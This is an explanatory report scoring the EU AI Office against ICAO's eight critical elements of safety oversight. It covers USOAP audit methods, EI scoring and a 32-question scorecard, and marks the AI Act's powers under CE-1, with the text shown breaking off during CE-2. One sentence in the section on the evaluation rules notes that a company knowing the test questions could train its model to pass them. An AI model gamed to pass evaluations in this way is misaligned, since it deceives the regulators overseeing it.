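# The EU AI Office scored against ICAO's eight critical elements of safety oversight

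## What ICAO audits and what the EU AI Office supervises

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a United Nations agency with 193 member states. Among other things, it audits whether each state can supervise the safety of its own airlines, airports, aircraft makers and air traffic services. The EU AI Office is a much younger body within the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises the companies that build general-purpose AI models, the kind behind today's chatbots. No international organisation audits the AI Office in the way that ICAO audits aviation regulators. But ICAO's list of what a safety regulator needs is public and detailed, ICAO has applied it to nearly every country, and much of it also makes sense outside aviation.

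### Why ICAO began to audit states

ICAO works under the Convention on International Civil Aviation, known as the Chicago Convention, which governments signed in 1944. The treaty recognizes that every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. So ICAO writes common rules but does not license pilots or certify airlines, and the states put the rules into national law and enforce them.

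The common rules are the Standards and Recommended Practices, or SARPs, in the convention's 19 annexes. A standard is a specification that ICAO regards as necessary for safety or regularity, and member states undertake to conform to it. ICAO regards a recommended practice as only desirable, and states undertake to try to conform. Article 38 of the convention lets a state depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO at once. According to ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* (2017), the state's duty to supervise rests on Articles 12, 37 and 38. In Article 37, states promise to work towards uniform rules. In Article 12, each state promises to keep its own regulations as close to ICAO's as it can, and to prosecute people who break them.

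ICAO calls this duty safety oversight, and currently defines it as "a function performed by a State" to ensure that people and organisations in aviation "comply with safety-related national laws and regulations". The 1999 and 2006 editions of the manual instead defined it as the means by which states ensure that the SARPs take effect. Under the current definition, airlines are measured against national law, and ICAO separately asks the state whether that law matches the SARPs. The change also makes the concept easier to apply outside aviation, because a public body can perform the function wherever someone must obey a safety law, whether or not that law is based on international rules.

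By the early 1990s, many states were clearly failing to oversee aviation safety properly. In the manual, ICAO calls missing or insufficient oversight "a common problem in States" and one reason why they could not fully comply with safety requirements. The reference entry *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* traces the concern to the 1992 session of the ICAO Assembly, the meeting of all member states, where delegates worried that some governments seemed unable to carry out their oversight functions at all. The Assembly responded with Resolution A29-13, which reaffirmed that each state is responsible for its own oversight and called on states to do the same. This was a fairly weak remedy, since a government could reaffirm the principle and still be unable to supervise its airlines.

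Six years later, the Assembly went further with Resolution A32-11 of 1998, which directed ICAO to set up regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonised audits, apply them to every member state, and disclose more of the results. Graham Warwick, who covered the Montreal meeting for the aviation press, wrote that the programme would reach all 185 states that were then members and would give ICAO its first "enforcement" powers (the quotation marks are his). FlightGlobal reported that governments agreed to use the audits only for safety, so that nobody could exploit them for commercial gain. Presumably they were concerned that a bad audit could be used against them in a dispute over landing rights.

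The result was the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP), which ICAO launched in January 1999. At first the audits covered only the three annexes on personnel licensing, the operation of aircraft and airworthiness. In 2001 the Assembly endorsed an extension to air traffic services, aerodromes and accident investigation, and in 2005 it extended the audits to every safety-related annex. The last big change came in 2010, when the Assembly resolved to move to what ICAO calls a continuous monitoring approach, because audits held several years apart go out of date in between. ICAO launched the new approach in January 2013 after a two-year transition.

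ICAO still audits states periodically under this approach, but it also collects safety information between visits through an online system that the states keep updated. If something looks wrong, ICAO can send a mandatory information request. If a state reports that it has fixed a deficiency, ICAO either sends a team to confirm it or, where documents are enough, checks the evidence from its headquarters. According to ICAO's published answers about the programme, it had carried out such activities in 187 member states, or 97% of the membership, by 1 January 2025. Those states are responsible for overseeing 99% of international air traffic.

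ICAO audits regulators and, in its own words, "does not directly audit the aviation industry or aviation service providers". Its auditors check whether the state has a law, inspectors, a surveillance plan and a record of problems followed up. If they look at an airline's file while at a ministry or civil aviation authority, they do so to find out what the authority did with it.

The distinction holds even for the most serious thing ICAO can record, a "Significant Safety Concern". ICAO raises one when a state lets an approval holder keep operating without meeting minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO explains that such a concern means the state's oversight is insufficient and does not necessarily indicate a particular safety deficiency. For the safety of a given carrier or airport, ICAO refers the public to the travel advisories of national or regional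 authorities. Similarly, a test built on ICAO's method can show whether the AI Office is equipped to supervise AI companies and whether it does so, but not whether any company's model is safe.

### The eight critical elements

ICAO's auditors look for eight things, which ICAO calls the critical elements of a state's safety oversight system and numbers CE-1 to CE-8. Their full text is in Annex 19 to the convention, the annex on safety management, and ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, reprints it. In one line each:

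- **CE-1, primary aviation legislation:** a law that provides for oversight and enforcement and gives inspectors access to aircraft, facilities, staff and records.
- **CE-2, specific operating regulations:** detailed rules under that law, in conformity with ICAO's annexes.
- **CE-3, state system and functions:** one or more authorities with stated safety tasks, enough qualified people and adequate money.
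- **CE-4, qualified technical personnel:** minimum qualifications for the technical staff, training at the start and afterwards, and records of it.
- **CE-5, technical guidance, tools and provision of safety-critical information:** what inspectors need to do their work in a standard way, plus guidance for the industry.
- **CE-6, licensing, certification, authorization and approval obligations:** a documented check that people and organisations meet the requirements before they may operate.
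- **CE-7, surveillance obligations:** planned inspections, audits and monitoring of those who already hold an approval.
- **CE-8, resolution of safety issues:** a documented process that gets known problems fixed in good time, with enforcement if necessary.

ICAO calls the first five critical elements the establishment elements, because a state must set them up, and the last three the implementation elements, because they are the oversight itself. The division isn't exact, since ICAO puts updating regulations under CE-2 and running the training programme under CE-4 but acknowledges in its manual that both are really matters of implementation. It is still useful for a young regulator, which can have a law and staff in place well before it has inspected anyone. ICAO attaches a set of standard questions to each element and reports the percentage that a state satisfies.

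The list has long been stable. ICAO first put the eight elements in an annex for airline operators only, and in 2013 it extended them to all of civil aviation through the new Annex 19. The latest revision, which ICAO sent to member states in *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), applies from 26 November 2026. It substantially changes the chapters on how states and companies manage safety, but it keeps all eight elements under the same headings and does not change the definition of safety oversight.

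### The AI Office and the models it supervises

The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of January 2024 as part of its directorate-general for digital policy, not as a separate agency. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, gives supervisory powers to the Commission, which exercises them through the AI Office.

National authorities enforce much of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office enforces the rules on transparency and prohibited practices for AI systems when the same company provides both the system and its underlying model, and for systems built into the very largest online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor handles systems that EU institutions use, and national authorities handle the rest. The AI Office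 is the supervisor of general-purpose models for the whole EU, and this part of its work most resembles an aviation authority's.

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many downstream systems or applications, regardless of how the company sells or releases it. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Act calls a company that builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model a downstream provider, and the duties on the model stay with the company that supplies it.

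Some of these models are classed as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and face stricter rules. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that can spread at scale through everything built on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation.

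A model can enter the stricter class in two ways. The first depends on how much computation was used to train it. The Act as adopted presumes that a model is in the top tier of capability once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Training compute is a crude proxy for danger, but a company can count it and can usually estimate it before training ends. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. When it does, it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument.

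The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as belonging to the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises on enforcement. It weighs criteria listed in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. It can adjust the threshold too as the technology changes. Designation has no close parallel in aviation, where nobody has to decide whether an aircraft is advanced enough to need supervision.

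Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers in the stricter class must also assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties and the power to enforce them did not arrive together, and the law firm WSGR, in an alert to clients of 3 August 2026, sets out the sequence:

- **2 August 2025:** the duties begin to apply to models that reach the market on or after this date.
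- **2 August 2026:** the Commission, through the AI Office, gains its powers to investigate and enforce.
- **2 August 2027:** the deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

For a year, providers of new models had legal duties that no one could enforce. The AI Office spent that year helping companies to comply, receiving information from them and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues. A model released in May 2025 has until August 2027 to comply. One released in October 2025 had to comply immediately, but the AI Office could not enforce this until August 2026. The AI Omnibus, the 2026 law that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, did not change the August 2026 date. As of December 2026, the AI Office has had enforcement powers for four months.

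### Who stands for whom

Applying ICAO's elements to the AI Office requires a counterpart for each party in aviation. The EU must stand in for the state, because the law comes from the EU and the Commission enforces it. ICAO's rules offer a partial precedent, since Annex 19 allows a state to delegate safety functions to a regional body. But a state that delegates remains responsible, whereas the Commission itself holds the powers over general-purpose models.

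In this comparison, the AI Office corresponds to the civil aviation authority and the model provider to the airline. The second match is looser, because an airline operates aircraft that somebody else designed, while a company that trains a model is at least as much like the designer. ICAO's term "service provider" covers both airlines and aircraft designers, along with repair shops, airports and flight schools, so the elements apply either way.

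ICAO's Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs) have no counterpart for general-purpose AI yet. An ICAO auditor can compare a state's regulations with an annex that the member states adopted together, but there is no such text to compare the EU's rules with. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it contains principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with no technical requirements for models. There is also a voluntary Code of Practice for model providers, but it is the EU's own.

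| Role | Civil aviation | General-purpose AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for oversight | The state | The EU |
| Carries out oversight | Civil aviation authority | AI Office |
| Is subject to oversight | Airline | Model provider |
| International standards behind the rules | SARPs | Nothing yet |

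## How ICAO turns oversight into a percentage, and how the method is applied here

The eight critical elements are broad. CE-3, for instance, calls for "sufficient and qualified personnel", and two auditors could easily disagree about whether a country has them. ICAO's several hundred standard questions are much narrower. The AI Office's score comes from the same procedure on a much smaller scale.

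### The protocol questions

ICAO's auditors work from a set of protocol questions. Each question belongs to one critical element and to one of eight audit areas: legislation, the organisation of the authority, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services, and aerodromes. ICAO bases the questions on the Chicago Convention, the SARPs and its own guidance, and revises them every few years. The 2020 edition, which auditors used from January 2022 to mid-2025, has 790 questions. The previous total was 943, according to ICAO's *Report on Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach Results*, which covers 2019 to 2021.

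The total has since risen again, to 851 questions in the 2024 edition, according to ICAO's *USOAP CMA Protocol Questions* (2026). That edition applies to audits that began after 1 July 2025. The additions mainly concern safety management, which is how governments and companies look for risks before an accident happens, and they include a ninth audit area on each government's own safety programme. ICAO did not apply the safety management questions until 1 August 2026. These questions are "undetermined" and do not affect a state's score until auditors have put them to that state.

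Every question comes with a list of things the state must have in place, headed "Guidance for Review of Evidence". The state has to implement everything on the list that applies to it. In ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, one of the common problems is the procedure for updating aviation regulations. Some states have such a procedure but still receive a finding because it sets unrealistic deadlines or leaves out the lawyers and technical experts who need to be involved.

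### How a state fails a question

The slides for ICAO's *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024) describe how a state first assesses itself in ICAO's online system, giving each question a status, adding explanatory remarks and attaching its evidence. The state also has to fill in checklists comparing its rules with 18 of the 19 annexes. ICAO does not validate what states enter in the system, but uses it to decide which states to visit and to prepare for the visits. It also considers earlier audit results, the amount of aviation in the country and the state's progress on known problems.

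A full audit usually takes about two weeks. ICAO had 114 auditors on its roster at the end of 2024 and relies on member states to nominate and lend experts. The auditors look for what ICAO calls objective evidence, which is verifiable information that supports the existence of a documented system and indicates that the system produces the desired results. A well-written manual that nobody uses should therefore not be enough, but outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a manual is used. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the programme's newsletter, describes training for more than 110 auditors on this point, ahead of the new safety management questions.

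The auditors then choose one of three marks: satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. If the state provides "insufficient or no evidence", the mark is not satisfactory, so the burden of proof is on the state. If it can't show that it has an inspection programme, for example, ICAO issues a finding, its formal record of a deficiency. Each finding concerns one question.

ICAO uses "not applicable" for questions about activities that a state doesn't have. A country where nobody designs or manufactures aircraft does not need inspectors for aircraft factories, so ICAO leaves those questions out until the situation changes. ICAO also says that CE-6 (approvals) and CE-7 (surveillance) do not apply to accident investigation, which is one of its audit areas. This sets a precedent for judging an authority on fewer than eight elements if its job does not include the others.

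ICAO's method has no mark for partial success. When ICAO began to assess governments' safety programmes separately, it used five levels of maturity, from 0 ("not present and not planned") through 2 ("present") to 4, for a system that has been effective for years and is still improving. Those assessments produced no findings and did not affect a state's score. For the new safety management questions, ICAO went back to satisfactory or not satisfactory, citing consistency. The disadvantage is that a state halfway through building something gets the same mark as a state that has never thought about it. This will matter for the AI Office, which is still building a good deal of its oversight system.

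### Closing a finding, and the more serious kind

After a finding, the state has to write and carry out a corrective action plan, which ICAO defines as a plan to eliminate the cause of the deficiency. The question becomes satisfactory only when the state has resolved every deficiency in the finding and ICAO has verified the evidence, so a promise or a draft law does not change the mark.

This can take years, but a determined state can raise its score substantially. African Pilot (2026), an aviation magazine, reported that ICAO's 2023 audit of Nigeria left 53 aerodrome questions unsatisfactory and gave the country 57.5% in that area. After a validation mission in 2026, the preliminary aerodrome score was 95.16%, and Nigeria's overall score had risen from 70.23% to 91.45%. The aerodrome scores fit a total of about 124 applicable questions, with roughly 71 satisfactory in 2023 and 118 in 2026,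 so ICAO would have closed some 47 aerodrome findings. Worldwide, the backlog seems to be growing, as ICAO identified 2,862 findings in 2025 and closed 985.

Some deficiencies are too urgent for a corrective action plan. ICAO raises a Significant Safety Concern when a state lets an approval holder keep operating below the state's minimum requirements and ICAO's standards, and the risk is immediate. A state could therefore have hundreds of findings and no Significant Safety Concern, for example if its training records are disorganized but no unfit airline is flying. A state with a Significant Safety Concern must take immediate action to resolve it, which ICAO calls a mitigating measure. ICAO also labels some protocol questions as priority questions because they bear strongly on operational safety. It warns that a low score on these can indicate a higher risk of a Significant Safety Concern.

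ICAO may also use a Significant Safety Concern to put pressure on states that postpone audits. States postponed ten planned audits or other activities between 2022 and 2024. An advisory group recommended that ICAO consider an escalating response to postponement requests, starting with a mandatory information request and possibly ending in a Significant Safety Concern. ICAO reports that its audit manual now deals with this.

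The AI Office's scorecard has no equivalent, because the definition requires an approval that the authority could withdraw and an international standard that the holder fails to meet. General-purpose AI has no such standard yet.

### The percentage

ICAO calls the final figure effective implementation, or EI, and the formula is simple:

**EI (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100**

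If 750 questions apply to a state and it satisfies 525 of them, its EI is 70%. The calculation excludes questions that don't apply. ICAO uses the same formula for each element, for each audit area, and for CE-6 to CE-8 together, which it calls the implementation EI. The figure measures a state's capability to oversee aviation, which may or may not correlate with its accident rate.

Every question has the same weight in the total, but some elements have many more questions than others. In the 2020 edition, CE-6 (approvals) has 233 and CE-1 (primary legislation) has 30. A state that failed only the CE-1 questions would have an EI of 96%, though in practice a state without a law would fail most of the others too. Still, the overall EI depends heavily on approvals and is a rather weak measure of the quality of the law.

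A state's score also depends on when ICAO last examined it. Validation missions re-examine only the questions that a state has failed, so they tend to raise its score and cannot lower it. Full audits can raise or lower it. ICAO compared successive audits of the same states between 2014 and 2024 and found 50 cases in which the score rose, by an average of 20.76 points, and 39 in which it fell, by an average of 15.34. A state that ICAO hasn't audited for a decade may well have had a fall that large without anybody recording it. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took over the programme in 2026, told ICAO's newsletter that there is a clear need to explore time limits for old audit results, though ICAO has made no formal decision.

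Anyone can look up a state's EI by technical area in ICAO's interactive *Safety Audit Results* viewer and compare it with the global average. The individual findings are in a restricted system for member states, so outsiders usually can't check the marks behind the percentage.

### Where states are weakest

ICAO published ten-year results for the 159 of its 193 member states that had received at least one audit or validation under the continuous monitoring approach. The table shows the 2014 and 2024 averages beside the number of questions in each element.

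| Critical element | Questions (2020 edition) | EI 2014 (%) | EI 2024 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE-1 Primary legislation | 30 | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| CE-2 Operating regulations | 109 | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| CE-3 State system and functions | 72 | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| CE-4 Qualified technical personnel | 51 | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| CE-5 Guidance, tools and information | 130 | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
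| CE-6 Licensing and approval | 233 | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| CE-7 Surveillance | 113 | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| CE-8 Resolution of safety issues | 52 | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |
| Overall | 790 | 62.47 | 68.67 | +6.2 |

States are fairly good at granting approvals (74.0%), less good at checking on the holders afterwards (63.1%), and worst at getting known problems fixed (CE-8, 57.1%). The CE-8 figure has also barely improved in ten years. The five establishment elements gained 9.6 points on average, and the three implementation elements only 3.7. Passing laws and publishing manuals is apparently much easier than getting airlines to comply.

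ICAO reports that about 45% of states have not fully implemented a surveillance programme that covers all their airlines. About 40% have no working procedure for escalating from fines to restrictions or suspensions when an airline does not correct a deficiency in time. Almost 60% have no process for acting against an aerodrome operator that leaves deficiencies uncorrected.

Staffing, covered by CE-4, is the other weak point. CE-4 improved more than any other element, but it started from 48.5% and is still close to the bottom. Only 40% of states have properly implemented a training programme for airworthiness inspectors. ICAO describes the lack of a mechanism to ensure enough personnel as the main obstacle to effective oversight, and it points to the high pay that industry and other authorities offer qualified staff.

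Scores vary widely around these averages. By the end of 2024, ICAO counted 86 states with an EI of 75% or higher. The average for CE-8 was 35.7% in western and central Africa and 70.5% in ICAO's European and North Atlantic region. The European and North Atlantic region scored above the world average on all eight elements, and its weakest was CE-4, at 67.3%. It is probably a fairer comparison for an EU body than the world average, although many of its 56 states are not in the EU.

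The rise since 2014 calls for some caution, partly because ICAO changed the questions during the decade and recalculates scores when it does so. ICAO also attributes part of the increase between 2019 and 2021 to the pandemic, when it replaced many audits with validation missions. The 34 states outside the sample include six that ICAO has never audited, among them Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, and including them would presumably lower the average. African Pilot gives a slightly higher global average of 70.4% for 2026.

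### Thirty-two questions for the AI Office

The AI Office's scorecard has 32 questions, four for each element, numbered in order from Q1 to Q4 for CE-1 through Q29 to Q32 for CE-8. The questions follow the wording of the elements in Annex 19, adapted to the AI Office and the model providers. For example, CE-4 requires states to keep training records for their technical staff, so one of its questions is whether the AI Office does.

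The questions were selected, adapted to AI and marked for this comparison. ICAO did not write them or award the marks. Anyone who disagrees with a mark can change it and recalculate the total.

The marks are based on the public record as of 4 December 2026. Each question is marked satisfied, failed, without public evidence, or not applicable. As in ICAO's audits, a requirement that the AI Office only partly meets counts as failed. A question also fails if the record shows that something required does not exist. "Without public evidence" means the record contains no evidence either way. Some questions will inevitably get this mark, because a regulator can have good internal procedures that it never publishes. ICAO's auditors can interview inspectors and ask for internal manuals, and the state has months to prepare its evidence. The AI Office has had no such opportunity.

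There are two reasonable ways to treat the silent cases, so the scorecard gives two totals. For the strict score, a question without public evidence counts as failed:

**Strict score (%) = satisfied ÷ applicable × 100**

For the lenient score, it drops out of the calculation:

**Lenient score (%) = satisfied ÷ (satisfied + failed) × 100**

The strict score follows ICAO's rule that a state without evidence has not satisfied the question. But ICAO applies that rule only after its auditors have asked the question. When they haven't asked it yet, as with the new safety management questions, ICAO leaves it out, as the lenient score does. Neither rule quite fits the AI Office, because nobody has asked it the questions.

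The strict score is biased against the AI Office because it falls when the Office keeps things confidential, even for good reasons such as protecting a company's trade secrets. The lenient score is biased in the Office's favor, since keeping quiet about failures raises it.

### An example with invented marks

Suppose all 32 questions apply and the AI Office satisfies 14, fails 10, and has no public evidence for the other 8. These numbers are made up to show the arithmetic. The table also gives the result if four of the ten failed questions did not apply.

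| Invented case | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 satisfied, 10 failed, 8 without evidence | 14/32 = 43.75% | 14/24 = 58.3% |
| The same, but four failed questions are not applicable | 14/28 = 50% | 14/20 = 70% |

In the first case, a full audit with access to internal documents would find that the AI Office satisfies some of the eight unknown questions and not others. If the Office failed all eight, its score would stay at 43.75%. If it passed all eight, its score would be 22/32, or 68.75%, so the lenient score is not an upper limit. The lenient score assumes that the Office does as well on the questions outsiders can't check as on the ones they can. This could be too generous, since organisations like to publish what they are proud of, or too harsh, since inspection manuals are often internal.

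The lenient score can also rise when the AI Office publishes less. If the Office had published nothing about five of its ten failures, those questions would move to "without evidence". The lenient score would rise to 14/19, or 73.7%, and the strict score would not change. A large gap between the two scores mostly means that the AI Office has published too little for anyone to judge.

In the second case, ruling four questions not applicable raises the strict score by about 6 points and the lenient score by almost 12, although the AI Office has done nothing differently. If the four had come from the eight questions without evidence, the strict score would still be 50%, but the lenient score would stay at 58.3%. A ruling of "not applicable" therefore needs a good reason. The hardest case is CE-6, which covers approval before an activity begins.

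With so few questions, small differences in score mean little. Changing one mark moves the strict score by about 3 points when all 32 questions apply, against 0.13 points in a full ICAO audit with 790 questions. If all four of an element's questions apply, its strict score can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. A score of 66% for the AI Office would therefore not be good evidence that it is a worse supervisor than the average aviation state, which scores 68.67%.

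The scorecard has the same number of questions for each element, which also changes the weights. CE-6 to CE-8, the implementation elements, make up half of ICAO's 2020 questions but only three-eighths of the scorecard. Giving the eight elements equal weight would only raise the world average from 68.67% to about 69.4%. But the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and if it does better on establishment than on implementation, equal weights will give it a higher score than ICAO's weights would.

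## The law and the detailed rules (critical elements 1 and 2)

The AI Office satisfies only two of the eight questions, although the first two critical elements should be the easiest for such a young regulator and the EU has a detailed AI law. The Office has no right to enter a model developer's premises or question its staff, no independent body investigates serious incidents, and the detailed safety rules are in a voluntary code. Even so, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) counts the Office's powers over model providers "among the most far-reaching" that any government has claimed over advanced AI.

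### What CE-1 requires

CE-1, as set out in Annex 19, requires powers of oversight, enforcement and access, and an aviation law that is "comprehensive and effective" and suits the size and complexity of the state's aviation.

In its manual, ICAO is more specific. The law should let the authority issue and amend detailed regulations, restrict an airline's operations, suspend or revoke its approvals, and fine it. For accidents, the law should set up an independent investigation authority, give investigators the powers they need, protect certain investigation records, and require immediate notification. The AI Act has a counterpart for most of these, but not all:

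| AI Act | Power or right | Counterpart in an aviation law |
|---|---|---|
| Article 88 | The Commission alone supervises model providers, through the AI Office | A named authority |
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | Access to records |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model and get access to it | Access to aircraft |
| Article 93 | Request measures, up to withdrawal or recall | Restrictions, suspension, revocation |
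| Article 94 | Procedural rights for providers | Not part of CE-1 |
| Article 101 | Fines | Financial penalties |
| None | Enter premises and interview staff | Access to facilities and personnel |
| None | Investigate serious incidents independently | Accident investigation authority |

### The powers over model providers

The AI Office's role rests on Article 88 (reprinted in DATUREX's *Art. 88 AI Act*), which gives the Commission exclusive powers over general-purpose models. National authorities can ask the Commission to use these powers but can't use them themselves. Christoph sees this as an advantage over the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce. Critics have accused some of these authorities of applying the GDPR inconsistently or with too few staff.

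Article 89 gives downstream providers a right to complain, according to Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions*. A complaint must describe the facts and name the provisions that the model provider has allegedly infringed. Complaints could be a useful source of information, because downstream providers may notice missing documentation before the AI Office does.

The Commission will usually start with Article 91, which lets it require a provider to hand over documents and information. According to Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' briefings, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn about fines. The AI Office sent its first requests in August 2026.

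If the information is insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel raises an alert about systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for evaluations and the procedure for fines. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it came into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began.

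Under the regulation, the Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it, and can ask to inspect and modify the system's state during a test. Evaluators can get every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. The power over logging is sensible because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them.

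The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, either from an open call or directly from the Scientific Panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months, but none of these ties automatically rules an expert out. Providers can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

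If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it request that a provider comply with its duties or reduce a systemic risk. In the most extreme case, it can have the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. Before requesting any of these measures, it can hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider may offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. A recall achieves less if the provider has published the weights, because the provider can't retrieve downloaded copies.

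The European Commission also gave itself the power to order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market. To use this power, it must find a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and a prima facie infringement of the Act by the provider. The legal basis may be weaker than for the other powers, because the Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which concern the arrangements for evaluations and the procedure for fines. A provider could well argue in court that banning a model, even temporarily, goes beyond procedure.

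Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies already have under EU product law, such as the right to know the grounds for a measure and to respond. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider's outside lawyers and experts can usually read the Commission's whole file, including confidential documents that the provider itself may not see. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if it continues, from the day it stops. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, but the total normally can't exceed ten years.

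The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for providers that ignore a request for information or refuse access to a model, but Mondaq applies the 3% maximum to these cases too. Mondaq appears to be right, because the lower figures come from Article 99(5), which concerns AI systems, and Article 101 sets a single maximum for every violation it lists.

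### Inspections, and what the omnibus added

These articles let the AI Office demand written answers and invite a provider to a dialogue, but they don't let its officials enter a building or interview an employee, for example to ask a laboratory's head of security who has access to the weights.

They do have such powers in another part of their work. The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026 and added Article 75a to the AI Act. The article lets AI Office officials enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its books and data, ask staff for explanations, record the answers, and seal rooms during the inspection. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses an inspection.

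But Article 75a covers only AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and only those the AI Office supervises. The omnibus expanded this group to include systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines, and systems built on a model from another company in the same corporate group. It left some areas to national authorities, including products under EU product-safety law, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border control, financial institutions and the courts.

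The European Union explained the difference by the AI Office's role. For AI systems, the Office acts as a market surveillance authority, the kind of national body that checks products on sale and already has inspection powers. For general-purpose models, the Commission already had exclusive powers under Article 88, which the omnibus left unchanged.

Suppose a developer has its laboratory in San Francisco and a sales office in Dublin, and sells a chatbot that runs on its own model. AI Office inspectors could enter the Dublin office to ask about the chatbot, but not to ask how the company assessed the model's systemic risks. They could not enter the San Francisco laboratory for either purpose, even though the Act applies to providers wherever they are established (Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the developer sold only the model,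 the inspectors might have no power under Article 75a to enter even the Dublin office.

The AI Office may have a partial workaround. It can use what it learns in an inspection only "for the purpose of this Regulation", but that means the whole AI Act, including the rules for models. So if inspectors came across evidence about the model while investigating the chatbot, they could perhaps use it. A court would presumably object if the chatbot investigation was only a pretext.

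### The marks for CE-1

The AI Office satisfies two of the four questions, which gives it 50% on both the strict and the lenient score.

**Q1. Does the law name and empower an authority? Satisfied.** The authority is formally the Commission. The Act's definition of the AI Office, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, describes it as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. This doesn't affect the mark, because ICAO lets each state decide how to organise and name its authorities. CE-3 covers whether the AI Office has the staff, money and independence it needs.

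**Q2. Does the law give access to models, facilities, personnel and records? Failed.** The AI Office has excellent access to models, in some ways better than what an aviation inspector needs, and good access to records, but it has no access to facilities or personnel. ICAO requires access only "as applicable", but both are applicable here. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect the model's physical infrastructure as well as the model. The AI Office's defenders could say that visiting a building would reveal little about software, but nobody can check the locks of a data centre through an online interface. Employees can also know about problems that were never documented, and they may be more candid in an interview than their employer's lawyers are in a written reply.

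**Q3. Is there a legal basis for restrictions and penalties? Satisfied.** The Commission can restrict a model, have it withdrawn and fine its provider. It can't suspend or revoke an approval, since model providers don't need one, but withdrawing a model from the market has much the same effect. If a court struck down the interim measures, Articles 93 and 101 would still be enough for a score of Satisfied.

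**Q4. Does the law provide for independent investigation of serious incidents, with protected records? Failed.** Providers of models with systemic risk must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office, which is also the only body that would investigate them. ICAO wants a separate investigator, partly because the regulator's own mistakes may have contributed to an accident. The experts whom the Commission can appoint under Article 92 aren't independent in this sense, because they evaluate models on the Commission's behalf.

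The records also lack the protection that aviation's accident investigation rules give to material such as cockpit voice recordings, which restrict its use for other purposes so that people will speak openly. The Commission's confidentiality rules protect business secrets but explicitly allow it to disclose and use whatever it needs to prove an infringement, so a provider's candid incident report could help the Commission fine it.

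### What CE-2 requires, and the duties in Articles 53 and 55

CE-2 covers the detailed regulations under the primary law. Under ICAO's definition, they must provide for standardised procedures, products, services, equipment and infrastructure, and conform with the annexes to the Chicago Convention. According to the manual, regulations should be "comprehensive, clear, consistent and up to date", and both the industry and the inspectors should be able to use them in their daily work.

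The state doesn't have to regulate every operational detail, which ICAO considers neither feasible nor desirable. An airline writes its own operations manual, and the regulations require it to submit the manual to the authority. The authority uses the manual to decide whether to certify the airline and to check on it later. The regulations have to be specific enough for the authority to judge whether the manual is adequate.

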